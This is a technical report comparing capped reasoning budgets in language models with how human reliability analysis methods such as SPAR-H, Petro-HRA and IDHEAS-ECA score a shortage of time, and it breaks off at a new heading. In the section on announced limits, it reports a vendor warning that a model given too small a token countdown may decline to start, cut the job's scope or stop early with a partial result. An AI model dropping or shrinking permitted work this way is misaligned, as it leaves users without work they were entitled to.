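# Capped reasoning in language models compared with too little time in human reliability analysis

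## What a reasoning budget is and why it might act like a time limit

A reasoning budget is the number of tokens, or small units of text, that a language model may use to work on a problem before it answers. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how often people will fail at a defined task. When people are short of time, the standard HRA approach is to multiply their usual chance of error. A model that runs out of tokens is superficially similar to an operator who runs out of minutes, because both limits restrict how much work can go into an answer and may make the answer worse. Measurements can do much to show whether the same multipliers describe both.

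### Tokens, traces and the reasons for a limit

A language model produces its output one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Each token requires another run through the whole network, called a forward pass, so an output of 2,000 tokens needs about twice as many passes as an output of 1,000.

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, checks and second attempts before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) splits a model's output $y$ into two parts, $y = y_r y_a$, where $y_r$ is the trace and $y_a$ is the answer. Either part can be empty. OpenAI's developer guide puts the length of a trace at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the complexity of the problem.

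The trace matters because each new token depends on the text before it, so later steps can use or correct earlier ones. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model went through the word "raspberry" to count the letter r and got 2. The researchers replaced the marker that would have ended the reasoning with the word "Wait", and the model went over the word again and got 3. If a limit had stopped the model between the two counts, its answer would have been wrong.

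Generating reasoning tokens takes time and costs money. OpenAI does not show customers these tokens but bills them as output tokens. Its help pages explain that limiting a response's length saves money, because customers pay per token, and returns the response sooner. Server operators also care about throughput, the number of requests a server can handle in a given time. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the limit on output tokens as the one setting that controls waiting time, cost and throughput together. A limit also protects against unproductive reasoning. A model can start repeating itself and use up all its tokens on reasoning. Twist and colleagues say that such a model can "fail slowly": the developer waits, pays for the computation and receives no usable code.

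The effect of a limit depends on how long the model's output would have been without one. Nie and colleagues write $L(q)$ for this natural length on a question $q$. A cap of $b$ tokens that the prompt doesn't mention changes nothing when $L(q) \le b$ and cuts the output short when $L(q) > b$. The same cap can therefore be ample for one question and far too small for another, and models can differ in this way on the same question.

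Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, notes that the cap belongs to the software around the model, not to the model itself. It is either a value someone chose or the software's default. A failure rate measured under a cap therefore describes the model and the cap together. Verma also points out that waiting time depends on the scheduler, the workload and how the machine manages memory. The same 6,000 tokens can take longer on a busy server than on an idle one, even though the model has the same room to reason. Tokens are therefore a better unit than seconds for the comparison with people.

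### Four kinds of limit

Operators can hold reasoning down in several ways, and four of them matter here.

1. A hard cap ends generation at a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has given an answer.
2. A forced answer also comes at a fixed point, but the software closes the unfinished trace there and makes the model answer from what it has written so far.
3. An instruction to be brief, or training that rewards brevity, leads the model to write a shorter trace in the first place.
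4. Early exit stops the reasoning when a signal, such as an answer that has stopped changing, suggests that more would not help.

The hard cap is the bluntest of these, and it is common in commercial systems. In OpenAI's interface, a single number limits the reasoning and visible answer together, so that $|y_r| + |y_a| \le B$ for a cap of $B$ tokens. When the output reaches the cap, the response is returned with the status "incomplete". This can happen before the model has produced any of the visible answer. OpenAI's sample code sets a cap of 300 tokens and includes a branch for this case, and the company advises developers new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

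Forcing the model to answer when it reaches the limit avoids an empty response. In the version Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing, the software adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and optionally the words "Final Answer:", and the model then gives its current best answer. *LLM Complexity* (2026) describes a way to use this for measurement, in which the researchers generate one long trace for each problem, cut it at a series of lengths and ask for an answer at every cut. Because all the answers come from the same trace, a difference between two budgets reflects the extra tokens and not chance variation between separate attempts.

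Forced answers and early exit can be hard to tell apart, partly because Muennighoff and colleagues use "early exit" for a stop at a fixed count. It is useful to distinguish them by their trigger. A forced answer comes at a fixed count regardless of how the work is going, whereas early exit depends on a signal that is supposed to reflect that.

A figure such as "4,000 tokens" only partly describes a limit. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define a budget as a ceiling on total cost, $\sum_t c(o_t) \le B$, where each $o_t$ is one operation (producing a token, say) and $c$ is its cost in some declared unit. They distinguish three ways a run can end: the model produces its own end marker, the output reaches a length cap, or a controller outside the model stops it. If the software can find no answer in a stopped output, the run still counts, with an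 invalid answer. They also object that researchers treat different procedures as interchangeable because each has a number called a budget, which makes results hard to compare. The same problem arises when comparing these results with a table from human reliability analysis.

### What human reliability analysis does

*KRAIL* (2024) describes HRA as a systematic method for evaluating the likelihood of human errors in complex systems, particularly in high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. (KRAIL itself is a framework in which language models help the analyst. Treating the model as the worker whose errors need estimating is a different exercise.)

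A risk model of a nuclear plant contains failure rates for pumps and valves. It also needs the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task, such as noticing that a pump has stopped and deciding what to do. The task has to be specific, such as identifying a leak in time, because a risk model can't use a general statement that operators make mistakes.

People fail more often in some conditions than in others, and HRA calls such a condition a performance shaping factor (PSF). Available time is one and stress is another. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe how this works in SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, a method in wide use among industry and regulators. The analyst starts from a fixed base rate, which depends on whether the task consists mainly of thinking or mainly of acting.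 SPAR-H lists eight PSFs, and for each of them the analyst picks the level that fits the situation and reads off a multiplier. In the simplest case, with one PSF out of the ordinary,

$$\text{HEP} = \text{base probability} \times \text{multiplier}.$$

For diagnosis, which means working out what has happened and what to do about it, the base probability of failure is 0.01. Suppose a crew would need 30 minutes on average to diagnose a fault and has 20, or two thirds of the average required time. In SPAR-H, this is "barely adequate time" and has a multiplier of 10, so the estimated probability of failure is $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$. If nobody could do the task in the time available, the level is "inadequate time" and the analyst sets the probability to 1.

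These figures come from one method, SPAR-H. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued step-by-step guidance for risk analysts who use it, but NRC staff have also developed a newer method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. SPAR-H is convenient for a comparison because its arithmetic is simple, but a model could fail to match its multipliers and still match people.

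### The question, and two differences to keep in view

Diagnosis is the part of SPAR-H that most resembles what a reasoning model does, and the question is easiest to state in terms of diagnosis. Suppose a model normally spends 9,000 tokens on a kind of problem and someone caps it at 6,000. Does its failure rate rise about tenfold? Is there a lower cap at which it is certain to fail?

There is some reason to expect a cap on reasoning to act like a time limit. Hariri and colleagues observe that a model working along a single line of reasoning can recover from an early misconception only by revising it further along the same line. Cutting the last third of the trace can remove some of those revisions, much as an operator in a hurry may never check the gauges a second time. But the last third might only check an answer that was already right, in which case the cut would do little harm as long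 as the software still obtained the answer. The effect could be far below or far above tenfold, and we can't tell which from the general argument.

The same model with the same number of tokens may be certain to fail under one kind of limit but not under another. Under a hard cap too small to hold any answer, the failure rate is 1 because there is nothing to mark. If the limit instead forces the model to answer at the same point, even a random choice on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time.

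Models and operators also differ in how exactly their use of a budget can be measured, which affects how much any match between them would mean. Software counts a model's tokens exactly, and OpenAI returns the number of reasoning tokens with each response. For an operator, an HRA analyst has to estimate both the minutes available and the minutes required. The exact count is less of an advantage than it seems, because it measures the tokens the model used, while SPAR-H divides the time available by the time the task requires. If a model repeats itself for 3,000 tokens, the count includes them even though the task didn't require them.

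The other difference is that a model may have no information that a limit exists. An operator who can see a clock may skip checks, call for help or settle for a rougher diagnosis. A model under an unannounced cap makes no such adjustments. All else being equal, it writes the same text up to the cutoff as it would with no cap. Some systems do tell the model about its limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature that shows the model a running countdown of the tokens left for a whole job, including tool use. The model may overrun this advisory budget, but a separate setting enforces a hard cap on each request. Anthropic warns that a model with a countdown far too small for the job may decline to start, reduce the job's scope or stop early with a partial result. This is closer to how a person behaves under time pressure, so results from announced and unannounced limits should not be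 grouped together.

### The analyst's procedure

SPAR-H's multipliers apply to people in power plants. An analyst who wants equivalent multipliers for a language model has to calculate them from measured failure rates, which takes five steps.

1. Read the HRA scale, to see which ratios of available to required time it distinguishes and what multiplier it attaches to each.
2. Estimate how many tokens the task requires. A sensible start is to run the model without a tight limit and record how much it uses, which is also Anthropic's advice to developers before they set a budget. Natural length is only a stand-in for the requirement, for the reason already given.
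3. Measure failure under the kind of limit that the system will actually have. Verma asks for four things beside every accuracy figure: the configured maximum, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of outputs that reached the cap, and the conditions under which the software stops. Without them a reader cannot tell a model that got the answer wrong from one that never reached it.
4. Convert the failure rates into a multiplier. Plain division works when failures are rare and breaks down when they are common, because a model that already fails 20% of the time cannot fail ten times as often. Odds avoid the ceiling. With invented figures, a rise in failures from 20% to 50% takes the odds from 0.25 to 1, so the odds multiplier is 4, although the failure rate has grown only 2.5 times.
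5. Compare the result with the HRA multiplier at the same ratio of available to required. A value near 10 at two thirds would be a match at one point on the scale. To claim more than that, the analyst needs several budgets, since two curves can cross once and have nothing else in common.

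## How human reliability analysis scores a shortage of time

SPAR-H has five levels of available time. The multipliers are the same for diagnosis and for action (carrying out a decision, such as closing a valve), but the levels are defined differently. For diagnosis, the table condenses the SPAR-H manual's definitions, as reproduced in Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*. For action, it follows the method's worksheets. The last two columns give the HEP when every other factor is normal, as listed in Boring and Blackman (2007), *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. The base probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

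| Level | Time available for diagnosis | Time available for action | Multiplier | HEP, diagnosis | HEP, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Too little, whatever the operators do | Too little to carry out the action | None (failure is certain) | 1 | 1 |
| Barely adequate | Two thirds of the average time required | About equal to the time required | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Nominal | Enough on average | Somewhat more than the minimum required | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
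| Extra | One to two times the nominal time required, and over 30 minutes | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Expansive | Over twice the nominal time required, and over 30 minutes | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

"Barely adequate" therefore means different things for diagnosis and action. A crew with 20 minutes for a 30-minute diagnosis is at this level. An operator who needs 30 seconds to close a valve is at this level with 30 seconds available, but at "inadequate" with only 20. The difference makes sense if the time required for an action is close to a physical minimum. Diagnosis has no such minimum, and some crews will work out the fault well before the average crew does. Anyone who borrows the multiplier of 10 has to say which definition they are using.

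The scale also has gaps. A crew with half the average diagnosis time has less than the "barely adequate" level describes, but its failure isn't certain, and SPAR-H has no value between the two. At the other end, a crew that needs 5 minutes and has 15 gets no credit for "extra" time, because it falls short of the 30-minute minimum.

### Where the diagnosis numbers come from

The numbers come from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook appeared in 1983. The first version of SPAR-H, in 1995, combined time with stress, complexity and workload in a single factor, and distinguished only inadequate, adequate and expansive time. In 1999 its developers split that factor into three and added the "barely adequate" and "extra" time levels. They based the new time factor on THERP's Table 20-1, which gives the probability that control room staff will fail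 to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time.

In the table below, the 10-minute row comes from Laumann and Rasmussen, and the other probabilities come from Boring and Blackman. The last column, added here for comparison, is calculated by division.

| Time after the event | THERP's probability of failed diagnosis | SPAR-H level | Time divided by 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | Inadequate | 0.03 |
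| 10 minutes | 0.5 | None | 0.33 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | Barely adequate | 0.67 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | Nominal | 1 |
| 60 minutes | 0.001 | Extra | 2 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | Expansive | 48 |

The probabilities agree exactly with SPAR-H's. The 30-minute entry is the base probability, 0.01, and each multiplier is another entry divided by 0.01. For "barely adequate" time, the multiplier is $0.1 / 0.01 = 10$. The 0.1 is the 20-minute entry, which also fits the definition of "barely adequate" time because 20 minutes is two thirds of 30.

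The fit depends on treating 30 minutes as the average time that a diagnosis requires, which is doubtful. Boring and Blackman link the figure to the "30-minute rule", a general rule about how long operators should have before they must act. That makes it a design allowance, and a prudent allowance would be longer than the average crew needs. THERP's numbers also suggest a shorter time. If we read the table as a record of how quickly crews reach a diagnosis, half of them do so within 10 minutes and 99% within 30. The typical crew would then need about 10 minutes, half of the 20 minutes that SPAR-H treats as a shortage.

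SPAR-H took probabilities that THERP assigns to times in minutes and assigned them to fractions of the required time. This makes the method usable for tasks of any length. It also assumes that a shortage of time affects a crew with 4 minutes for a 6-minute diagnosis as much as one with 20 minutes for a 30-minute diagnosis, and THERP's table contains no test of that assumption.

### How much is judgment

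The diagnosis multipliers are based on THERP, but experts used their judgment to match THERP entries to SPAR-H levels. The action multipliers have less support. Boring and Blackman's mapping gives a THERP probability for diagnosis at every time level but none for action, so the action multipliers seem to have been carried over from diagnosis.

The multipliers below 1 are harder to classify. Boring and Blackman write that the developers inferred these values by expert judgment, with no direct link to THERP or to empirical data, and kept them conservative to avoid giving too much credit. But their table matches "extra" and "expansive" time to THERP's 60-minute and one-day entries. A multiplier of 0.01, which cuts the estimated failure rate a hundredfold, is also hard to call conservative, and Laumann and Rasmussen call it "very optimistic". For diagnosis while a plant is shut down or at low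 power, SPAR-H lets the analyst choose any value from 0.1 to 0.01 instead.

Boring and Blackman warn that the underlying data may not combine by multiplication and that the factors may not be independent. The NRC acknowledges that many conventional HRA methods lacked a strong data basis, and that the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. The multiplier of 10 is best treated as a documented convention with some support from an older table, rather than a measured property of people working with two thirds of the time they need.

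### The missing ten-minute entry

Laumann and Rasmussen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, object that SPAR-H skips the 10-minute entry. Its probability of 0.5 would correspond to a multiplier of 50, and Boring and Blackman give no reason for leaving it out. Laumann and Rasmussen suggest that "barely adequate" describes this entry better than the 20-minute one. They propose a revised scale:

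- not enough time, with certain failure
- extreme time pressure, with barely enough time for the task, and a multiplier of 50
- high or moderate time pressure, with a multiplier of 10
- nominal time, with a multiplier of 1
- extra time, with a multiplier of 0.1.

The suggestion about the label is questionable, because SPAR-H defines "barely adequate" as two thirds of the required time, which would be 20 minutes of a required 30, not 10. The omission matters more for the scale itself, which jumps from a 10% chance of failure straight to certainty, although the table SPAR-H draws on has a value of 50% in between. Restoring that value would give the analyst a score for a crew that is in serious trouble but could still succeed.

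Other methods also support a value of 0.5. Laumann and Rasmussen cite a comparison by Reer and Sträter of several curves that relate available time to failed diagnosis. All the curves had a failure probability of 0.5 in the first minutes after an event, but they differed in how many minutes this lasted and, somewhat, in when the probability fell to 0.1. Laumann and Rasmussen describe their proposal as work in progress and say that the levels still need definitions in minutes.

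Their second complaint is that SPAR-H counts time pressure twice. The manual puts time pressure under stress, which is a separate factor from available time, although a shortage of time usually causes it. Under one of the SPAR-H guidelines, "available time" can also include the feeling of being hurried. In an earlier study by Boring, analysts' ratings of the two factors correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the ratings have in common, about 45% and 25%.

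Such a correlation could arise even if the definitions were perfectly separate, because real shortages of time make people anxious. There is still a risk of double counting. Suppose an analyst rates a crew's time as barely adequate, with a multiplier of 10, and then rates its stress as extreme, with a multiplier of 5, only because the crew has to hurry. The combined multiplier is 50, five times the multiplier for time alone.

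Laumann and Rasmussen add that the SPAR-H guidelines give very little help with estimating how long a task takes. That time depends on distractions, how long the procedures take to read, training, and whether the crew is fast and aggressive or slow and methodical. An error in the estimate can matter as much as the choice of multiplier, because the level depends on the ratio of available time to required time.

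### What Petro-HRA adopted

Laumann and Rasmussen both worked on Petro-HRA, an adaptation of SPAR-H for the oil and gas industry that includes much of this proposal. The slides *Petro-HRA* (Bye, Laumann and colleagues, 2016), from April of the year before the guideline came out, show the worksheet that analysts fill in. The next table compares the worksheet's levels for available time with the SPAR-H levels that have the same multipliers.

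| Petro-HRA level, by effect on performance | Multiplier | SPAR-H level |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high negative | None (failure is certain) | Inadequate |
| Very high negative | 50 | No equivalent |
| Moderate negative | 10 | Barely adequate |
| Nominal | 1 | Nominal |
| Moderate positive | 0.1 | Extra |
| No equivalent | 0.01 | Expansive |

Laumann and Rasmussen had suggested these multipliers two years earlier, including the addition of 50 and the removal of 0.01. The worksheet also replaces SPAR-H's general stress factor with "threat stress", which covers threats to the operator's own life, other people's lives, self-esteem and professional status. Time pressure isn't on that list, so an analyst has less reason to count it twice. A later revision clarified the text, added examples and split the guideline in two, according to *The Petro-HRA Project*, a page from IFE, the Norwegian institute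 that led the work.

Petro-HRA is also more explicit about what the analyst should compare. The slides define available time as the time from the cue for action to the moment when harm follows if nobody acts, and required time as how long operators take to complete the task successfully. To estimate both, *Petro-HRA, a New Method for Human Reliability Analysis in the Petroleum Industry* (Bye, Laumann and colleagues, 2016) recommends drawing up a timeline with the operators. The timeline shows how long each major task takes, which tasks can run in parallel and which have to wait for another to finish.

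SPAR-H, a nuclear method, and Petro-HRA, its petroleum descendant, score severe time pressure differently. If a language model's failures rose fiftyfold under a tight reasoning budget, the increase would fall outside SPAR-H's scale for time but within Petro-HRA's.

### Why the multiplier acts on the odds

Multiplying an error probability by several multipliers can give an impossible probability above 1. Suppose a crew has barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10), is under extreme stress (5) and faces a highly complex diagnosis (5). The combined multiplier is 250, so a base error probability of 0.01 becomes $0.01 \times 250 = 2.5$.

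SPAR-H has a correction for this. When three or more factors are negative, meaning that their multipliers are above 1, the worksheets tell the analyst to use an adjustment formula in place of plain multiplication:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N P}{N(P-1)+1}$$

Here $N$ is the base probability and $P$ is the product of all the multipliers. In the example,

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{0.01 \times 250}{0.01 \times 249 + 1} = \frac{2.5}{3.49} \approx 0.72.$$

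The formula looks arbitrary until we work out the odds of failure, the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding. The probability of succeeding is

$$1 - \text{HEP} = \frac{N(P-1) + 1 - NP}{N(P-1)+1} = \frac{1-N}{N(P-1)+1}.$$

Dividing the first expression by this one cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{\text{HEP}}{1-\text{HEP}} = P \times \frac{N}{1-N}.$$

So $P$ multiplies the odds of failure. In the example, the base odds are $0.01/0.99$, or about 0.0101. Multiplying by 250 gives odds of about 2.53, which convert to a probability of $2.53/3.53$, or about 0.72, the same as before.

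When failure is rare, multiplying the probability of failure and multiplying its odds give nearly the same result. With a multiplier of 10, a base probability of 0.01 becomes 0.1 if the probability is multiplied and 0.092 if the odds are. A base probability of 0.2 becomes 2, which is impossible, if the probability is multiplied and 0.71 if the odds are.

The rule about three factors still allows some probabilities above 1. SPAR-H's multiplier for a diagnosis with no procedure available is 50. Combined with the multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time, it gives $0.01 \times 50 \times 10 = 5$ from only two negative factors. The odds form would give 0.83, so there is a case for using it more widely than the worksheets require. But it only keeps the probability below 1, and doesn't remove Boring and Blackman's doubt about whether the effects of several factors combine this way in people.

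The HEP from the formula approaches 1 as $P$ grows but never reaches it. "Inadequate time" means certain failure, so the analyst can't treat it as a very large multiplier and has to enter 1 directly.

### A probability of running out of time

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, has no ladder of time levels. Xing and colleagues divide failure into two parts. The first, $P_t$, is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. The second, $P_c$, is the probability that people make a mistake in their thinking or in carrying out the action, even though they have enough time. The action succeeds only if neither happens, so the overall probability of failure is

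$$P = 1 - (1-P_c)(1-P_t).$$

Both times are uncertain. Crews differ in how fast they work, and plant conditions affect how long they have. The analyst therefore describes each time by a distribution and calculates

$$P_t = P(T_{\text{reqd}} > T_{\text{avail}}) = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - F_{\text{reqd}}(t)\bigr)\, f_{\text{avail}}(t)\, dt.$$

The first term is the chance that the crew needs longer than the available time $t$. The second term weights that chance by how likely $t$ is, and the integral adds up the results over all possible available times.

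Most crews finish an action at around the same time, but a few take much longer. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required. This distribution has a long tail on the slow side, and the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The recommendation draws on work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where analysts compared four distributions with recorded completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best.

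Xing and colleagues work through an example in which half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. On the logarithmic scale, the medians are about 3.0 and 3.4. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, which gives standard deviations of about 0.11 for the time required and 0.094 for the time available. They found $P_t$ by drawing a million random samples. When both distributions are lognormal, a short formula gives the same answer:

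$$P_t = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.0 - 3.4}{\sqrt{0.11^2 + 0.094^2}}\right) = \Phi(-2.76) \approx 0.0029,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. About 3 attempts in 1,000 run out of time, although the typical crew has 10 minutes to spare. If the cognitive part $P_c$ were 0.01 (an invented figure), the total would be $1 - 0.99 \times 0.9971$, or about 0.013.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions about available time. When Xing and colleagues fixed available time at exactly 30 minutes, $P_t$ fell to 0.00013, less than a twentieth of the original figure. When they used a Weibull distribution, which allows more very short times in this case, $P_t$ rose to 0.025. $P_t$ depends on how much the longest required times overlap with the shortest available times, and analysts usually have the least data on these tails of the distributions.

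### Time pressure as a separate influence

The calculation of $P_t$ assumes that people work at their normal pace. Extra mistakes caused by feeling rushed count towards $P_c$, where time pressure is one of 20 performance-influencing factors, this method's counterpart to SPAR-H's shaping factors. Three factors set a base error probability: how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Each of the other 17, including time pressure, has a weight equal to the error rate with the condition present divided by the error rate without it. The weights come from published studies or operational records.

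The weights add where SPAR-H's multipliers multiply. For a given type of cognitive failure,

$$P_{\text{failure}} = P_{\text{base}} \times \bigl(1 + (w_1 - 1) + (w_2 - 1) + \dots\bigr),$$

divided by a further factor if the crew has a real chance to catch the mistake. With invented weights of 3 for time pressure and 2 for poor training, the error probability is 4 times the base, where multiplication would make it 6.

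This division separates running out of time from making mistakes in a hurry, which addresses the double counting that worried Laumann and Rasmussen. However, real crews can often trade one risk for the other. A crew that speeds up is less likely to run out of time and more likely to make a mistake, but $P_t$ does not account for the added speed.

### The same shortage under both methods

The two nuclear methods can give very different results for what sounds like the same shortage. Xing and colleagues offer a shortcut for analysts who have only a single estimate of the time required. The analyst treats the estimate as the median of a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.28 on the logarithmic scale, a value derived from actions inside control rooms. The next table, calculated for this report, applies the shortcut to a task with a median of 30 minutes. For simplicity, it treats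 the time available as exactly known.

| Time available | IDHEAS-ECA: probability of running out of time | SPAR-H: total HEP for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 45 minutes | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.007 | 0.001 |

With 20 minutes available, SPAR-H gives the crew a 90% chance of success and IDHEAS-ECA gives it at most 7%, before any allowance for mistakes. Part of the gap may come from crews working faster under pressure, which $P_t$ does not account for. IDHEAS-ECA also counts the time needed to carry out the action and bring the plant to a safe condition, while the SPAR-H column covers only diagnosis.

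A more basic reason may be that the 1% failure rate in the row for 30 minutes isn't plausible if half of crews need longer than 30 minutes, unless they can speed up a great deal. SPAR-H's numbers make more sense if its "required" time is long enough for nearly every crew, as THERP's 30 minutes appears to be. If the median is instead 10 minutes, where THERP's missing entry would put it, the same shortcut gives a crew with 20 minutes a $P_t$ of only 0.007, well below THERP's 0.1.

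Changing the definition of "required" time can therefore move the estimate for one crew with 20 minutes from 0.007 to 0.93, a far larger difference than that between multipliers of 10 and 50. An analyst who uses a two-thirds ratio needs to say whether it is two thirds of the time a typical crew takes or of the time that would be enough for almost every crew.

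## Estimating how many tokens a task requires

Whether a budget of 4,000 tokens is short depends on how many the task requires, which can be defined in two ways for a language model. Natural length is the number of tokens the model uses without a cap, and token complexity is the fewest it can use and still succeed. For SPAR-H, the uncertainty about "required" time was between roughly 10 and 30 minutes, about a factor of three. The gap is often wider for language models. In the main study of token complexity, natural length averaged 2.6 to 11 times the minimum, depending on the model and the test.

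### Measuring natural length

To estimate natural length, an analyst runs the model on a sample of the questions it will face in use, with the same prompt and settings, and counts the tokens in each run. The runs should have no token limit, or the highest one the system allows. If a run still reaches the limit, its natural length is unknown, and the analyst shouldn't record it as if it had ended there. A useful report gives the mean, the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, the limit and the number of runs that reached it.

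*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) shows why the mean isn't enough. While reproducing earlier work on predicting wrong answers, Cochran checked whether a token limit was distorting the results. The test ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 50 questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a ceiling of 4,096 tokens. Of these runs, 22 finished in under 750 tokens and 11 ran past 4,000. The model either solved a problem quickly or began a long deliberation that might have continued far beyond the ceiling. The single-peaked lognormal curve that Xing and colleagues recommend for crews would fit these runs badly.

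Suppose the 22 short runs averaged 500 tokens and the 17 in between averaged 2,000 (both figures are invented). If the 11 long runs count as 4,096 tokens each, the mean is about 1,800. If they would have gone on to 16,000, it is about 4,400, and if even one would never have ended, there is no mean. The median is the same in every case because it depends only on the 25th and 26th shortest runs, which both finished. This is also a weakness, because the median would not change if the long runs became ten times longer.

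Two thirds of the lower mean is 1,200 tokens. That budget would be ample for all 22 short runs and less than a third of what the 11 long runs need. Only a few of the runs in between would have roughly two thirds of the tokens they need.

Lengths can be badly skewed even without a second peak. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) sorted 450 MATH-500 answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 into ten equal groups by length. The shortest group averaged 141 words and the longest 4,525. The group averages imply an overall mean of about 1,100 words and a median between 400 and 530. The longest tenth of the answers contained 41% of all the words.

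Those long answers were also the least accurate. The model was right 93% of the time in the third and fourth groups but 44% of the time in the longest group, perhaps partly because the researchers capped output at 8,192 tokens. The runs that raise the mean are often ones where the model got stuck, so they are poor evidence of what the question requires, and it helps to record the lengths of correct runs separately. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) gives some support for this. On questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy was highest when the trace was close to the mean length of the correct traces for that question, or slightly shorter.

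Estimating the upper tail of token use requires a large sample. Cochran also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without special training in long reasoning. In a first sample of 50 problems, its longest run was 1,004 tokens. On all 500 problems, the longest run that finished was 2,390 tokens, and two runs had not finished at 4,096. Small samples often miss rare long runs. If 2% of runs exceed some limit, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs exceed a limit, an analyst needs about 300 runs with no exceptions. That 1% is roughly SPAR-H's base error probability for diagnosis.

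Those runs should cover many different questions, because the length of a run seems to depend mostly on the question. Cochran repeated the 500 problems with much less randomness in the model's choice of words. Nearly every trace changed, but the median length hardly moved (471 tokens against 476), and of the roughly 225 problems that overran a 512-token cap, 195 did so both times. The question matters partly because of its difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best budget on MATH-500 rose from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest, so a figure pooled over both would be too high for the easiest questions and too low for the hardest.

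*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models produce shorter reasoning traces when a problem comes with a long input or in the middle of a conversation than when it is presented alone. With a long input, the part of the trace before the first candidate answer shrank by 12% and the part after it by 36%. An analyst who measures natural length on bare test questions may therefore overestimate it for a system that works with long documents.

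### The least a model can succeed with

Lee, Che and Peng (2025) introduced token complexity in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* and tested it on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered three sets of 500 mathematics questions under each of 31 prompts. The sets were MATH-500, a sample from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and a sample from MMLU-Pro Math (harder multiple-choice questions). One prompt was the usual "Think step-by-step", one asked for only the final answer, and most of the others asked for some kind of brevity, such as bullet points, only numbers, no proper grammar, Chinese, or a word limit.

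On MMLU-Pro Math, GPT-4o averaged 586 tokens and 81% accuracy when it worked step by step. When it wrote without proper grammar, it used 189 tokens and reached 79%. When it gave only the final answer, it used 10 tokens and reached 42%. Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against average length and found that nearly all the prompts fell on one curve. They concluded that the length of the reasoning mattered far more than its style.

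They explain the curve by a threshold for each question. If $t$ is the length of the model's output on question $i$ and $\tau_i$ is the token complexity, then

$$\text{the answer is correct} \iff t \ge \tau_i.$$

The paper's example is a MATH-500 question put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different prompts. In 29 of the 31 results, the answer was right if the output was longer than about 53 tokens and wrong if it was shorter.

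To estimate $\tau_i$, Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that sorted the 31 results into right and wrong with the fewest mistakes. If no prompt produced a correct answer, they set $\tau_i$ to infinity. The thresholds classified between 89.8% and 97.4% of results correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Using the thresholds to predict each prompt's accuracy on a whole dataset gave an average error of 1.4% to 6.3%.

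These percentages somewhat overstate how well the rule predicts, because Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same 31 results that it then classified. Easy questions also fit the rule whether or not length matters. If a model is right under 28 of the 31 prompts, a threshold of zero classifies 90% of the results correctly. Fitting the threshold on some of the prompts and predicting the others would be a harder test. The 53-token question is better evidence than the averages because it has both right and wrong answers, and length separates them.

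The word "minimum" also overstates what the experiment shows, because the models were prompted to write short solutions. If a model ordinarily spends 200 tokens on the 53-token question, a hard cap of 60 tokens would cut off its solution. An infinite threshold means only that nothing tried in the experiment worked. Nie and colleagues, for instance, found no solution to 31.8% of GSM8K questions at any reasoning budget up to 512 tokens, though many of them might well have been solvable with a larger budget.

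An analyst also can't get token complexity by dividing natural length by a constant. Lee and colleagues report that, for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro Math, the rank correlation between output length and token complexity ranges from 0.08 to 0.57, depending on the prompt. The models write more on harder questions, but only loosely in proportion to the tokens those questions need.

*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) uses "token complexity" for a different quantity, the minimum expected cost of reaching a chosen level of quality on a task. This cost counts both the tokens sent to the model and those it returns.

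### Later tests of the threshold

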